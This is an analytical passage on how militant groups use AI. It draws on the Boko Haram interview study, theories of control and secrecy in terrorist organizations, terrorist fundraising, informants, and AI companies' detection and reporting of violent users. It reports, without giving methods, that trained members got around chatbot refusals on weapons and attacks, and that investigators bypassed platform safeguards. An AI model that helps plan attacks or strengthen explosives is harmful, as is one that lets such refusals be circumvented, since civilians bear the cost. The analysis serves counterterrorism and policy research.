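Juelich's study *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy in July 2026, gives a very different picture. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Few researchers could have conducted these interviews. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade and told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that getting people to talk still took a lot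 of trust-building.

The Boko Haram conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), which does not. Former members of both said their factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

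Former ISWAP members described learning from foreign operatives, including some linked to the Islamic State, who held repeated training sessions in person between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. A former commander recalled a workshop in which the trainers, whom members called "the white guys", taught from a big screen. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the commander had never seen OpenAI's logo before. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave further help afterwards. JAS members said they had received training through other jihadist contacts.

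Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading between armed groups through the same channels that have long spread weapons and drone skills. If so, how fast a group adopts AI may depend more on its connections than on its members' schooling or the local internet. Juelich also argues that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates. This is a reasonable inference from how the Islamic State shares techniques among its branches, but the interviews cover only Boko Haram.

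Both factions then set up dedicated AI units, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people each. The units worked behind the front line, where they questioned the AI systems, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions across several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria.

Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They passed questions to a commander or the unit, which passed answers back. Leaders limited access to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). This control presumably slows fighters down, since one with an urgent problem has to wait for someone else to ask, which is one form of the security-efficiency trade-off.

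HSToday's account suggests that the capability is more durable because it rests on people, devices, payments and access rules rather than on any one member's knowledge. *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives this some support. It found a certain stability in the factions' structure even though individual leaders may be replaced or die. Still, a unit of five is small enough that one raid could destroy it.

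### Before, during and after operations

The interviewees said they used AI at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, it helped them identify weapons captured from the army, fix faulty ones and plan attacks. During operations, they asked it how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong. They also consulted it about logistics and keeping their activities secret.

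One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 fighters into battle and lost 60, and that with AI's help it came to see that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Boko Haram had been fighting since 2009, and its commanders might have learned this from their losses without a chatbot. The advantages of smaller, better-coordinated units are covered in standard military textbooks. But organizations often fail to learn from their losses, and a habit of asking an outside source what went wrong could help even when the answer is well known.

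Former members also said AI had made their explosives more powerful, the most serious gain they reported. The study has no measurements to confirm this claim.

Many of the other questions were mundane. Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" that helps with whatever problem comes up. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her research had also found terrorists using AI more for practical support than for futuristic weapons. Boko Haram already had the internet, experienced commanders and foreign experts. In an interview reported in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions.

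The AI systems sometimes refused requests about weapons and attacks. Interviewees called the refusals manageable, because selected members had learned to get around them and could ask the trainers for help. A beginner working alone would have had neither advantage. Some former members also said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's reported use of AI remained conventional.

### Crossing the trenches

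The episode that attracted the most attention began when defensive trenches stopped an ISWAP assault on a Nigerian military base. Commanders then asked a chatbot about jumping the trenches on motorcycles, an idea that came from a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died practicing the jump and eight made it. A former member said the fighters got across the trenches in a later attack.

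If those 26 were the only trainees, 69 percent of them died. The chatbot could describe a jump, but landing one takes balance and timing, which are tacit knowledge that the fighters had to acquire by trying. The former fighter who praised AI for its accuracy had contrasted it with trial and error, yet these fighters learned mostly by trial and error, and most of the deaths resulted from it.

ISWAP also needed motorcycles, somewhere to train, and commanders who could keep the exercise going after the first deaths, none of which advice could supply. A large insurgency can lose 18 people and carry on, but the United Freedom Front, which had seven known members, would have been wiped out well before anyone learned to jump. The same chatbot answer can therefore be useful to one organization and useless or fatal to another.

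It's hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The fighters got the idea from the film and the skill from practice, so the advice may have added little. It may have prevented even more deaths. It may also have misled them by making a desperate scheme look sound enough to try. Nobody ran the exercise without a chatbot for comparison, so the interviews can't show which of these is right. Some outside evidence suggests that the assault took place. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, matched the story to a contemporary report of a motorcycle attack on the town of Kukawa in which fighters crossed trenches, and provisionally dated the assault to November 25, 2024. The match is an inference, and it doesn't confirm the role of AI or the number of deaths.

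### What the interviews leave open

Juelich conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Most of the AI use that interviewees described dates from 2023 and 2024, and only one person could speak about 2025, so many were recalling events from a year or more earlier. UNIDIR's researchers, by comparison, spoke to two dozen defectors within about a month of their leaving.

The number of interviews can also overstate how much independent evidence there is. The 57 interviews were with 27 people, about two each, and a second interview with the same witness adds more detail than confirmation. Several people may have described the same training session. Because the factions restricted access to AI, members who had not been trained could report its use only second-hand.

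A bigger difficulty is that AI arrived together with the foreign trainers, who also brought equipment, contacts and perhaps military experience. If attacks improved after their visits, the interviewees might credit the chatbot for something the trainers had taught them. Separating the two effects would require a comparable group that got only the trainers or only the AI.

The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that could not otherwise have happened. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, when they killed 384 people, but it does not show that AI caused the increase. The training had begun by 2023, yet there were still only 20 attacks in 2024. The benefits may have taken time to appear, or the increase may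 have been unrelated to AI.

The AI systems have also changed since 2024. Companies say their safeguards have improved significantly, and the study did not test whether the group's methods would still work. However, GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four major platforms in spring 2026, and the models are now much more capable. What Boko Haram obtained in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what a trained unit could obtain today, which could be either more or less.

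### How far the study answers the skeptics

Glazzard and colleagues wrote in May 2026, two months before the study appeared, and Hegghammer's observation was about what jihadists appeared to be doing. The interviews are strong evidence against the skeptics on that point, at least for one major group, because people from two rival factions independently described training, specialist units and regular use. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the findings supported what his own research had begun to find.

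The study also suggests that outsiders had missed this because researchers mostly inferred jihadists' use of AI from their online posts, which show propaganda but not private questions to an AI about a jammed weapon. Wells's September 2025 account of slow adoption may be incomplete for the same reason. If only a few trusted people put questions to the AI, even many former members would know little about it.

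Hegghammer's explanation that jihadists have little operational need for AI is more convincing for some groups than for others. An insurgency fighting an army constantly meets new technical problems, such as captured weapons that nobody knows how to use or newly dug trenches, while someone planning to attack strangers with a knife meets few. Boko Haram's experience shows that some jihadists do see a need for AI, but small cells elsewhere may not see the same need.

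Two of the other supposed obstacles now look weaker. Low internet access matters less when a unit of five to 20 people can ask questions for a whole faction. The risk to legitimacy doesn't seem to have troubled the former commander quoted in the study's title, who expected help from both God and AI. A group can also use a chatbot for practical tasks such as engine repair while refusing to let it interpret scripture.

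The disagreement about capability is smaller than the headlines suggested. Nothing in the interviews shows AI creating a new kind of attack, and most of the reported gains are improvements to things Boko Haram already did, which Glazzard and colleagues would call gains in efficiency. Juelich agrees that the public debate has focused too much on catastrophic weapons and too little on everyday assistance, although she also treats the group's interest in mass-casualty weapons as a warning. The remaining dispute is whether everyday assistance adds up to a significant increase in violence, which the study was not designed to measure.

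Boko Haram was also unusually well placed to adopt AI. It had territory, money for subscriptions, people to spare for a specialist unit and an international network willing to send teachers. Most violent extremist organizations have none of these. A group that built a working AI unit without outside trainers would be more alarming, because it would show that isolated groups could learn the tools on their own.

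## Managing people and money in secret

Boko Haram's leaders limited AI use to a few trusted operators, which was easier because they held territory where they could watch their members. Even ordinary supervision is dangerous for a group in hiding, because any meeting, call or written report can lead the police to its members. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro (2013) traces this conflict between control and secrecy through groups on four continents since the 1880s.

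### Why members and leaders disagree

Leaders cannot do everything themselves, so they delegate planning, fundraising and recruitment. The people who do this work often have different goals from the leaders. Shapiro (2008) gives several reasons for this in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*.

People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. The Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group, repeatedly had trouble with combat units that pressed for more attacks than the organization wanted. Members in hiding also know less than their leaders about the political effects of what they do. Between 1979 and 1982, local Islamist cells in Syria carried out attacks that their leaders abroad opposed because those leaders had a better view of the wider situation. Isolation may also lead members of underground cells, such as those of Italy's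 Red Brigades, to lose sight of their original goals and value action for its own sake.

Even people with the same facts can interpret them differently. In 1999 the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian jihadist group, ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to the island of Ambon. The command's members resisted for several months because they thought the conflict there was political, not religious.

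The result is an agency problem, in which leaders struggle to control members they cannot easily watch or punish. Control matters because too much violence, or violence against the wrong people, can hurt a cause as much as too little. In 2005 senior leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, warning that otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets".

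### Why control exposes the group

In Shapiro's model, a group's options are points on a line, and one point, θ, would best serve the group's political goals. The leader knows θ, but the operative doesn't. An operative who did know it would still prefer θ − d, where d measures how far the two disagree. The leader can send messages about θ, but each one makes it more likely that the government will identify the group and that the operation will fail.

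Even if the leader and the operative want exactly the same thing, the leader has to choose between informing the operative and staying hidden. Disagreement makes this tradeoff worse, because an operative who knows that the leader has different preferences will suspect exaggeration and discount the message. The leader then runs the same risk of detection for less effect. The leader can punish disobedience, but only after finding out what the operative did, which requires more communication.

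Expense reports inform members as well as leaders. If leaders demand a separate entry for every payment, members learn that their leaders care about money. Shapiro therefore thinks it is a mistake to see these reports only as a way for leaders to check on members.

Suppose, for illustration, that each contact between members carries an independent 2 percent chance of discovery. The chance of discovery over n contacts is then 1 − 0.98^n. A leader who increases the number of contacts from ten to thirty to supervise a plot more closely therefore raises the risk of discovery from 18 to 45 percent.

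Real risks aren't independent, because a single discovery can expose many people. In 1986 French police seized a large cache of documents from the Basque separatist group ETA, which French and Spanish police used for a series of damaging raids. ETA still kept written records after that, and when French police captured one of its top leaders the next year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

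This is the security-efficiency trade-off, a secret group's choice between working well and staying hidden. According to Marone's (2014) review of Shapiro's book, Shapiro applies the idea separately to the use of money and to control over targets. The trade-off is harsher when members disagree more with their leaders, when the group's goals require selective violence, when operatives are unsure which attacks would help, and when the government puts heavy pressure on the group. A few like-minded friends who don't care whom they hurt need much less management, so they have less to gain from any tool that improves it.

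### Memoirs and captured files

The theory predicts that secret groups will keep dangerous records. To test this, Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, collected every memoir they could find in English, French and Spanish that described a person's activities in a terrorist group. They found 90, covering 32 groups from 1880 onward.

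The writers described significant agency problems in 57 of the memoirs and at least three levels of authority in 65. In 25, they mentioned monitoring that left records the authorities could have used against the group. The Polish underground in Warsaw had an audit department, and the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya required commanders to give villages receipts for the food they took. Twelve of the 32 groups had both a hierarchy and paperwork of this kind. Marone notes that Shapiro expanded the collection to 108 memoirs from 40 groups for the later book.

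These counts are probably too low, since details about filing expenses don't help sell a memoir. They also may not apply to all kinds of groups. Only eight of the 90 memoirs came from jihadist groups, and Shapiro deliberately used a definition that included some organizations others would call insurgencies. The memoirs are therefore good evidence about sizable organizations but weaker evidence about cells of half a dozen people.

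Captured files provide some of the missing evidence on jihadists. In October 2007 coalition forces raided a site near Sinjar, close to Iraq's border with Syria, and seized records of the Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. The 109 documents that Shapiro and Siegel studied include signed pledges, lists of fighters, receipts, and blank forms for tracking weapons and money. Anyone who received money had to sign once for receiving it and again to show how they had spent it.

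The paperwork also grew over time. A report from late 2006 covers nearly two months and groups spending under broad headings, while one from early 2007 covers fifteen days and lists every payment. The leaders warned of the security risk in one of their own memos on reporting, but they evidently thought control was worth it. Looting by people who claimed to act for the group had angered local Iraqis, and good accounts helped the leaders show that their organization was disciplined.

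Shapiro and Siegel caution that the documents are not a random sample and that the people who lost them may have been unusually inclined to keep records. Captured files in general also come only from groups that write things down, so they can show that some groups accept the risk of keeping records but not how many refuse it.

### Why memory is worth the risk

Chance plays a large part in whether an operation succeeds, so a leader learns little from a single failure. Suppose an honest operative succeeds 60 percent of the time, and one who steals part of the budget succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the leader initially thinks an operative is equally likely to be either, one failure raises the probability of theft only from 50 to 60 percent. Four failures in five attempts raise it to 77 percent. But without written records, that evidence can be lost, because the leader who saw the first attempt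 may be dead or in prison by the fifth.

Leaders also can't easily replace people who disappoint them, because few people will join and every recruit adds risk. Shapiro and Siegel model a leader with only two middlemen, one better than the other. When the better one fails, the leader would still prefer to use that person again immediately. The middleman knows this, so a threat of dismissal isn't credible. To make it credible, the leader has to be willing to use the worse middleman for a while, and both sides have to remember what happened before. This is one explanation for why groups keep using people they know are unreliable.

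### Why operatives run short of money

A similar conflict affects money. *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2007) examines why operatives are often broke while their organizations seem to have plenty. The chief logistician of the 2002 Bali bombing received far more money for it than he paid out, yet police caught him through a bank robbery meant to fund further operations. The 1993 attack on the World Trade Center is a less convincing example. Its leader, Ramzi Yousef, said that his cell had rushed the attack because it was running out of money, at a time when al-Qaeda's businesses in Sudan were earning enough to support thousands of followers, but his ties to al-Qaeda at that date are disputed.

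In their model, this happens because money passes through middlemen, who keep some of it. The leader cannot watch them closely without creating a security risk, and sees only whether an attack succeeds. Middlemen in distant countries are hard to punish, so the main sanction is to stop using them.

This sanction works only on people who expect to be around for a while. In another invented example, a middleman gets a new commission after each success and none after a failure. If he keeps $2,000 each time and succeeds 80 percent of the time, he can expect five commissions and $10,000 in total. If he keeps $5,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time, he can expect fewer than two commissions and about $8,300, so he does better by stealing less. Now suppose there is also a 30 percent chance of arrest after each commission. He can then expect only about $4,500 if he keeps $2,000 each time and about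 $6,900 if he keeps $5,000. In this example, the risk of arrest means the middleman does better by stealing more, even if the police never seize any money.

In the full model, leaders stop paying for attacks when middlemen are greedy enough and money is tight enough. Seizing a group's funds may therefore have little effect up to a critical point. Beyond that point, cooperation begins to break down and further seizures have a disproportionately large effect.

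Al-Qaeda's internal correspondence records such disputes. In February 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then its second-in-command, wrote to a cell in Yemen to complain about its accounts. The cell had spent 45 percent of the $22,301 it received on salaries, and Zawahiri objected that little of the money had helped the organization's activities. The recipient responded by quitting. Punishing members who know secrets is difficult because they can defect. Another member, Jamal al-Fadl, stole money, and when he was found out he fled and went to the US government for protection. A study of Palestinian groups in Lebanon between 1976 and 1983, which Shapiro and Siegel cite, found that groups that punished disloyalty had to pay higher wages.

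These cases show that skimming happens, but not that it explains most shortages. Moving money also risks discovery, so a cautious leader might underfund a distant cell even if every intermediary were honest.

### Could AI do the managing?

AI would relieve this bottleneck if it let leaders supervise people with less exposure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a similar claim about cooperation between groups, suggesting that AI could help groups find partners, lower the risk of exposure, and take over routine communication and logistics that now require networks of people. They think AI might shorten a process like Iran's, which took four decades of training, weapons and funding to build a network of allied armed groups.

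In August 2026, the staff of the Small Wars Journal concluded from the Boko Haram study and an article on AI-assisted plots that AI was "automating operational planning, organizational adaptation, and decision-making". That overstates the Boko Haram evidence, because the group's commanders still made the decisions.

AI would clearly make some staff work easier, such as translating letters, adding up expenses and summarizing reports. But a shortage of clerks probably isn't holding many groups back. The Islamic State of Iraq produced its forms without AI. Groups limit their paperwork because somebody might capture it, and producing it faster doesn't reduce that danger. AI might even increase the danger, because records are more useful when software can search and compare them, so leaders have a reason to collect more.

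Spotting cheating may not be leaders' main problem either. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander accused the group's explosives expert of taking 75,000 rupees for a family trip, spending 40,000 on tickets and keeping the rest. He noticed this without software, just as Zawahiri noticed the faults in the Yemeni accounts. Zawahiri's difficulty was that he had no power over the man he had caught. AI can also help the person writing a false report as much as the person checking it.

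AI helps even less with the problem of the leader's private knowledge. In Shapiro's model, the operative needs to know what would best serve the group at that moment, but a public chatbot has no access to what the leaders know or intend. The leaders would have to send it that information, and someone might intercept that message too.

Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian terrorist networks, which found that trust in operational leaders mattered more than ideology and that the strongest ties were personal. They judge it unlikely that AI will increase attacks through better coordination in the near term, because rivalry and mistrust remain and AI cannot yet replace long relationships. They consider such an increase a realistic possibility in the future, but with low confidence, and they know of no case in which AI has let groups coordinate in a way that was infeasible before.

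More checking can also damage existing trust. During fighting in the Indonesian district of Poso in late 2000, oil workers who were giving money to local jihadist groups appointed an auditor to make sure the money arrived. The auditor worsened tensions between Jemaah Islamiyah and an allied militia so much that members of the two groups needed formal permission to share weapons, which they had done freely before. An AI auditor might be cheaper and more accurate, but the people it checked would still know that someone suspected them.

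The theory has a weakness that gives more support to the claim about AI. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA reorganized and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control, which the trade-off seems to rule out. Shapiro answers that the group had introduced new "organizational technology" and that such innovations are rare. Marone finds this too brief and asks whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro claims. If they are, AI could conceivably be another innovation of this kind. But the IRA changed the structure of its units, the training of members and internal discipline, and these changes worked only because members went along with them. AI can draft new rules, but leaders would still face the original problem of getting members to obey them.

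AI could matter more by reducing the number of people who need managing, because a task that software completes needs no operative who might steal, disobey or inform. In the earlier example, if AI removed ten of the thirty contacts, the chance of staying hidden would rise from 55 to 67 percent. An 18 percent chance that the AI's records exposed the group would cancel that gain. The gain also assumes that software can replace those ten contacts. Software might replace contacts made to exchange information, but somebody still has to carry cash, run a safe house and decide whether a newcomer is an informant.

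### AI agents

This possibility has become more serious because of AI agents, which carry out a long series of steps after a single instruction. They now do office and software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent might therefore fill some of a group's jobs, which a chatbot that only answers questions cannot do.

No published case appears to show a militant group using AI agents to run its organization. Boko Haram's units, the best-documented example of organized use of AI, relied on people at every step. The closest claim is in Alexe's *Agentic Smurfing* (2026), which says that by late 2025 the Islamic State's Afghan branch and fundraising networks linked to Hamas had begun to move cryptocurrency in more automated ways. It adds that autonomous agents could do this work and that such groups could exploit them. But ordinary software has long been able to make repeated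 payments, so automated transfers aren't evidence that agents were involved.

The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. The Boko Haram interviews mostly concern a time when AI agents were far less capable. A group that used an agent to keep its books would also have no reason to publicize it, and outsiders might learn of it only from a captured computer.

### Fraud and fundraising

Criminals and governments have more documented uses of AI for financial purposes than terrorist groups do. *AI-Age Terrorist Financing* (Blazakis, 2026), a briefing for the British defense institute RUSI, separates direct uses of AI, such as writing fundraising appeals, from indirect ones, such as fraud whose proceeds later pay for terrorism. It found that confirmed public examples of direct use by terrorists "remain limited".

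| Use of AI | Who has done it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages that trick people into giving access or information | Hackers linked to North Korea and Iran | Documented cases |
| Fake images or video to pass identity checks at financial companies | Not attributed to terrorists | Documented attempts |
| Appeals for donations to terrorist groups | Terrorist groups or supporters | Few confirmed cases |
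| Agents that move donations | Nobody identified | Raised as a possibility |

The cases involving states are a poor guide to what a militant group could do. Arnold (2026) warns in *Algorithms of evasion*, another RUSI paper, that North Korea and Iran may move from using AI to help evade sanctions to letting it run parts of the process. Both have professional hackers or financial networks to build on, and territory where foreign police cannot arrest the people doing the work. Most violent extremist organizations have no such hackers, networks or territory. Ordinary crime is a closer comparison, because some groups already live partly off theft and fraud and could copy or buy whatever works for criminals.

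Blazakis argues that AI could change the economics of fundraising, which resembles marketing in its reliance on emotional stories and signs of trustworthiness. AI can produce appeals for many audiences and languages at almost no cost. Blazakis tested companies' policies by making two openly improper requests, about terrorist fundraising and money laundering, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all three refused both. The briefing presents this as modest reassurance, which seems right because two undisguised requests are a very easy test.

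AI could make appeals easier to produce, but whether that would bring in much more money depends on what limits donations now. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, describes online fundraising in *Detecting and Disrupting Terrorist Financing Activity* (2026). Fundraisers often pose as humanitarian charities, collect many small donations, and build trust with supporters over time before asking for money. AI could help with the writing and perhaps with the long conversations that build trust. It would help less if donors fear prosecution or doubt that their money will arrive.

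FATF lists AI-driven content as one of several developments widening the opportunities for abuse, along with encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and payment tools inside apps. Older methods are still in use, and FATF's 2025 survey describes a wide range of them, including cash couriers, informal money brokers, banks and shell companies. *Innovation at the Margins, but Continuity at the Core*, Insight Threat Intelligence's review of a February 2026 report by UN monitors, concludes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State still rely mainly on established methods. One of the novelties it singles out involves satellite internet rather than AI. The Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate in central Africa, reportedly used it to convert cryptocurrency.

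The record may be incomplete because few governments are looking for such cases. Fewer than 30 percent of the jurisdictions that contributed to FATF's 2026 report cover terrorist financing through social media and messaging apps in their national risk assessments. Investigators who see an appeal for money may also be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Even if AI did bring in more money, it would affect violence mainly indirectly, by helping a group grow or survive. Most estimates that Shapiro and Siegel reviewed in 2007 put terrorist groups' spending on attacks at less than 10 percent of their income. Most of the rest goes to keeping the organization alive. Of 23 international attacks attributed to al-Qaeda since 1995, only those of September 11 appeared to have cost as much as 1 percent of its annual budget. Extra income could affect violence more directly if a group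 was already so short of money that its leaders had stopped funding attacks.

Who raised the money would also matter. In the underfunding model, leaders can influence a middleman only by changing the funding or choosing somebody else. A cell that could support itself through AI-assisted fraud would need neither the leader's money nor approval. The organization might then be richer but its leaders weaker, and it might commit more of the violence they had been trying to restrain.

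## Informants, surveillance and the traces AI use leaves

A member who talks to the police can end a secret group, which makes informing a greater threat than theft or disobedience. Researchers can study how often this happens because a plot that ends in arrests usually leaves court records and press reports. Such plots are a large part of what extremists do. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), which describes a Norwegian dataset on Western Europe, finds that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 percent of jihadists' attack activity there.

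### How plots come to light

Dahl's *The Plots that Failed* (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. Outsiders, mostly police and intelligence agencies, stopped 128 of them. The plotters called off nine, 15 failed when they were attempted, and 24 failed for unclear reasons.

Of those 128 plots, 89 were in the United States. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped uncover 66 of those 89, and wiretaps and internet monitoring helped uncover 11. Chance encounters helped uncover eight, including a 1988 case in which a Japanese Red Army member was arrested after a state trooper noticed him at a highway rest stop. Abroad, foreign intelligence and military operations helped uncover 22 of 39 plots, and human sources helped uncover 14.

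*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined where the first clue came from in 68 foiled plots from 1999 to 2009. Federal law enforcement provided it in 20 cases, the public in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence agencies in 13. In 12 plots, the would-be attackers had tried to involve someone who was already an informant or undercover agent. Police discovered nearly one in five plots while investigating what looked like ordinary crime.

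The third dataset comes from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. Its *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Interventions wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of them.

| Dataset | What the researchers recorded | Informants and tips | Surveillance and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl, 89 domestic plots | Every factor that contributed | 74% (includes undercover agents) | 12% intercepted communications |
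| Strom and colleagues, 68 plots | Who supplied the first clue | 29% the public | 19% intelligence agencies |
| START, foiled jihadist plots | The main factor | 29% informants, 17% community or family tips | 36% surveillance |

The shares differ partly because one plot can fit more than one category. In the 2007 plot against Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, a member of the public went to the police. The FBI then placed an informant among the suspects, and later a second one to check on the first. That case could count under either public tips or informants.

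START's category of surveillance is also broad, so it isn't a measure of mass data collection, which seems to have contributed little. IBTimes UK reported a review by the think tank New America in which National Security Agency surveillance made up only 7.5 percent of the methods that detected terrorism suspects.

Tips from the public seem to matter more for mass attacks in general than for jihadist ones. The Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks* summarizes research on over 600 American plots, some with personal rather than ideological motives, and credits public reporting for almost two-thirds of the foiled ones. Jihadists may attract more informants and surveillance than other would-be attackers, which would leave fewer of their plots for the public to discover.

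All these figures describe known plots. Dahl points out that a study of failed plots can't show how often police had informants near plots that succeeded. Some foiled plots might have failed anyway. In 12 of START's cases, the authorities knew of the plan from the start but waited until the final step to intervene, mostly while undercover officers supplied weapons that didn't work. Critics call some of these operations entrapment. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* recommends "a solid dose of skepticism", partly because states may manipulate information about plots to justify their countermeasures.

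### What infiltration does besides arrests

An informant can damage a group without causing an arrest. Members who suspect someone is talking to the police share less with each other and turn away newcomers. They may also divide the work so that nobody knows the whole plan, which makes the security-efficiency trade-off worse. Cooperation with other groups becomes riskier too, since each ally may bring its own informants.

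Leaders who hunt for informants can harm their group more than the informants do. In the 1980s the Communist Party of the Philippines, which was fighting a guerrilla war, killed hundreds of its own members and supporters as suspected government agents. Abu Nidal, who led a Palestinian militant group, also had hundreds of his followers killed that decade.

Most victims of such purges are probably loyal, because informants are rare. Suppose a group of 50 has one informant, and its leaders would accuse an informant 90 percent of the time and a loyal member 10 percent of the time. On average they would accuse 0.9 informants and 4.9 loyal members, so about five in six of the accused would be loyal. Members who see this have a new reason to leave or to go to the police for protection.

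Infiltration can harm the state as well. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the British Army ran an agent known as Stakeknife inside the Provisional IRA unit that hunted informers. Operation Kenova, a police investigation into the case, concluded in 2024 that the agent's work had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

The overall effect of mistrust is hard to estimate. The datasets count plots, so they omit attacks that groups never attempted because of mistrust. The historical evidence probably overrepresents spectacular purges, since groups that quietly recovered from a betrayal left less to write about.

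### Asking a machine instead of a person

A plotter who asks a chatbot for advice instead of a person has one fewer potential informant to worry about.

In START's data, two-thirds of the American jihadist plots involved only one person, so many of the plotters had no accomplices for AI to replace. But true lone wolves, who had no direct outside guidance or face-to-face contact with people they took to be like-minded, accounted for only 14 percent of plots. Many people who planned to attack alone were therefore still in touch with somebody, sometimes an informant. The police could lose leads if such people confided in a chatbot instead.

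About 63 percent of the people START classed as lone wolves or possible lone wolves had some success, compared with roughly 21 percent of all plots. Isolation may explain only part of that gap. Someone who confides in an undercover officer is very likely to fail and no longer counts as a lone wolf, which raises the success rate of those still counted.

Asking a chatbot for advice instead of other people also doesn't prevent families and neighbors from noticing that a person has changed. In Boko Haram, fighters passed their questions through commanders and specialist units, so using AI may have increased the number of people who knew about an operation.

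When plotters ask a chatbot for help instead of other people, the police lose possible leads that AI companies would have to replace. If 100 plotters each asked three people for help, and each person had an independent 10 percent chance of telling the police, the police would hear about 27 of the plotters on average. If all 100 asked a chatbot instead, its provider would have to notice and report 27 of them to match that. AI companies don't publish the figures that would show whether they report close to that share.

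### What AI companies notice and report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles threats of violence on ChatGPT. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. OpenAI bans users it decides have broken its rules on violence. It investigates the most serious cases further and tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, but it does not report most bans to anyone outside the company except the user.

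OpenAI's decision to ban an account without telling the police became a political issue in Canada. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not told the police because it had found no credible and imminent planning.

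O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for reporting users, partly because they may not spell out their plans, and would now report the same account. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for not alerting the police, according to DW, and the premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Nobody can know whether a report eight months before the attack would have prevented it. The police would have needed grounds to act, or time to keep watching the attacker.

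In other cases OpenAI did go to the authorities. A former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT about plans to kill an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported the conversations to the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) adds that he had told ChatGPT he owned several guns, but that his lawyer later said he had none. The referral exposed real threats, but whether it stopped a murder is uncertain.

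*ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik* (Barić, 2026) reports a similar case in Brazil, where an alert from ChatGPT reached the FBI and police then arrested a farmer suspected of planning to kill his eight-year-old son.

None of these cases involves a member of an extremist organization, so they are a poor guide to how well companies detect such members. The Boko Haram interviews are less encouraging, because whatever detection companies had in 2023 and 2024 did not stop a large, notorious group from using AI regularly. Companies may have improved their detection since then, and they may have banned some of the group's accounts without saying so.

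Anthropic, which develops Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but the company did not report how many of them had anything to do with extremism (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed 398,000 bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or about 11 percent. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so this figure is not an error rate for all bans.

The number of government requests to OpenAI rose sharply from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Trust & transparency* page and an earlier report.

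| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records other than content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

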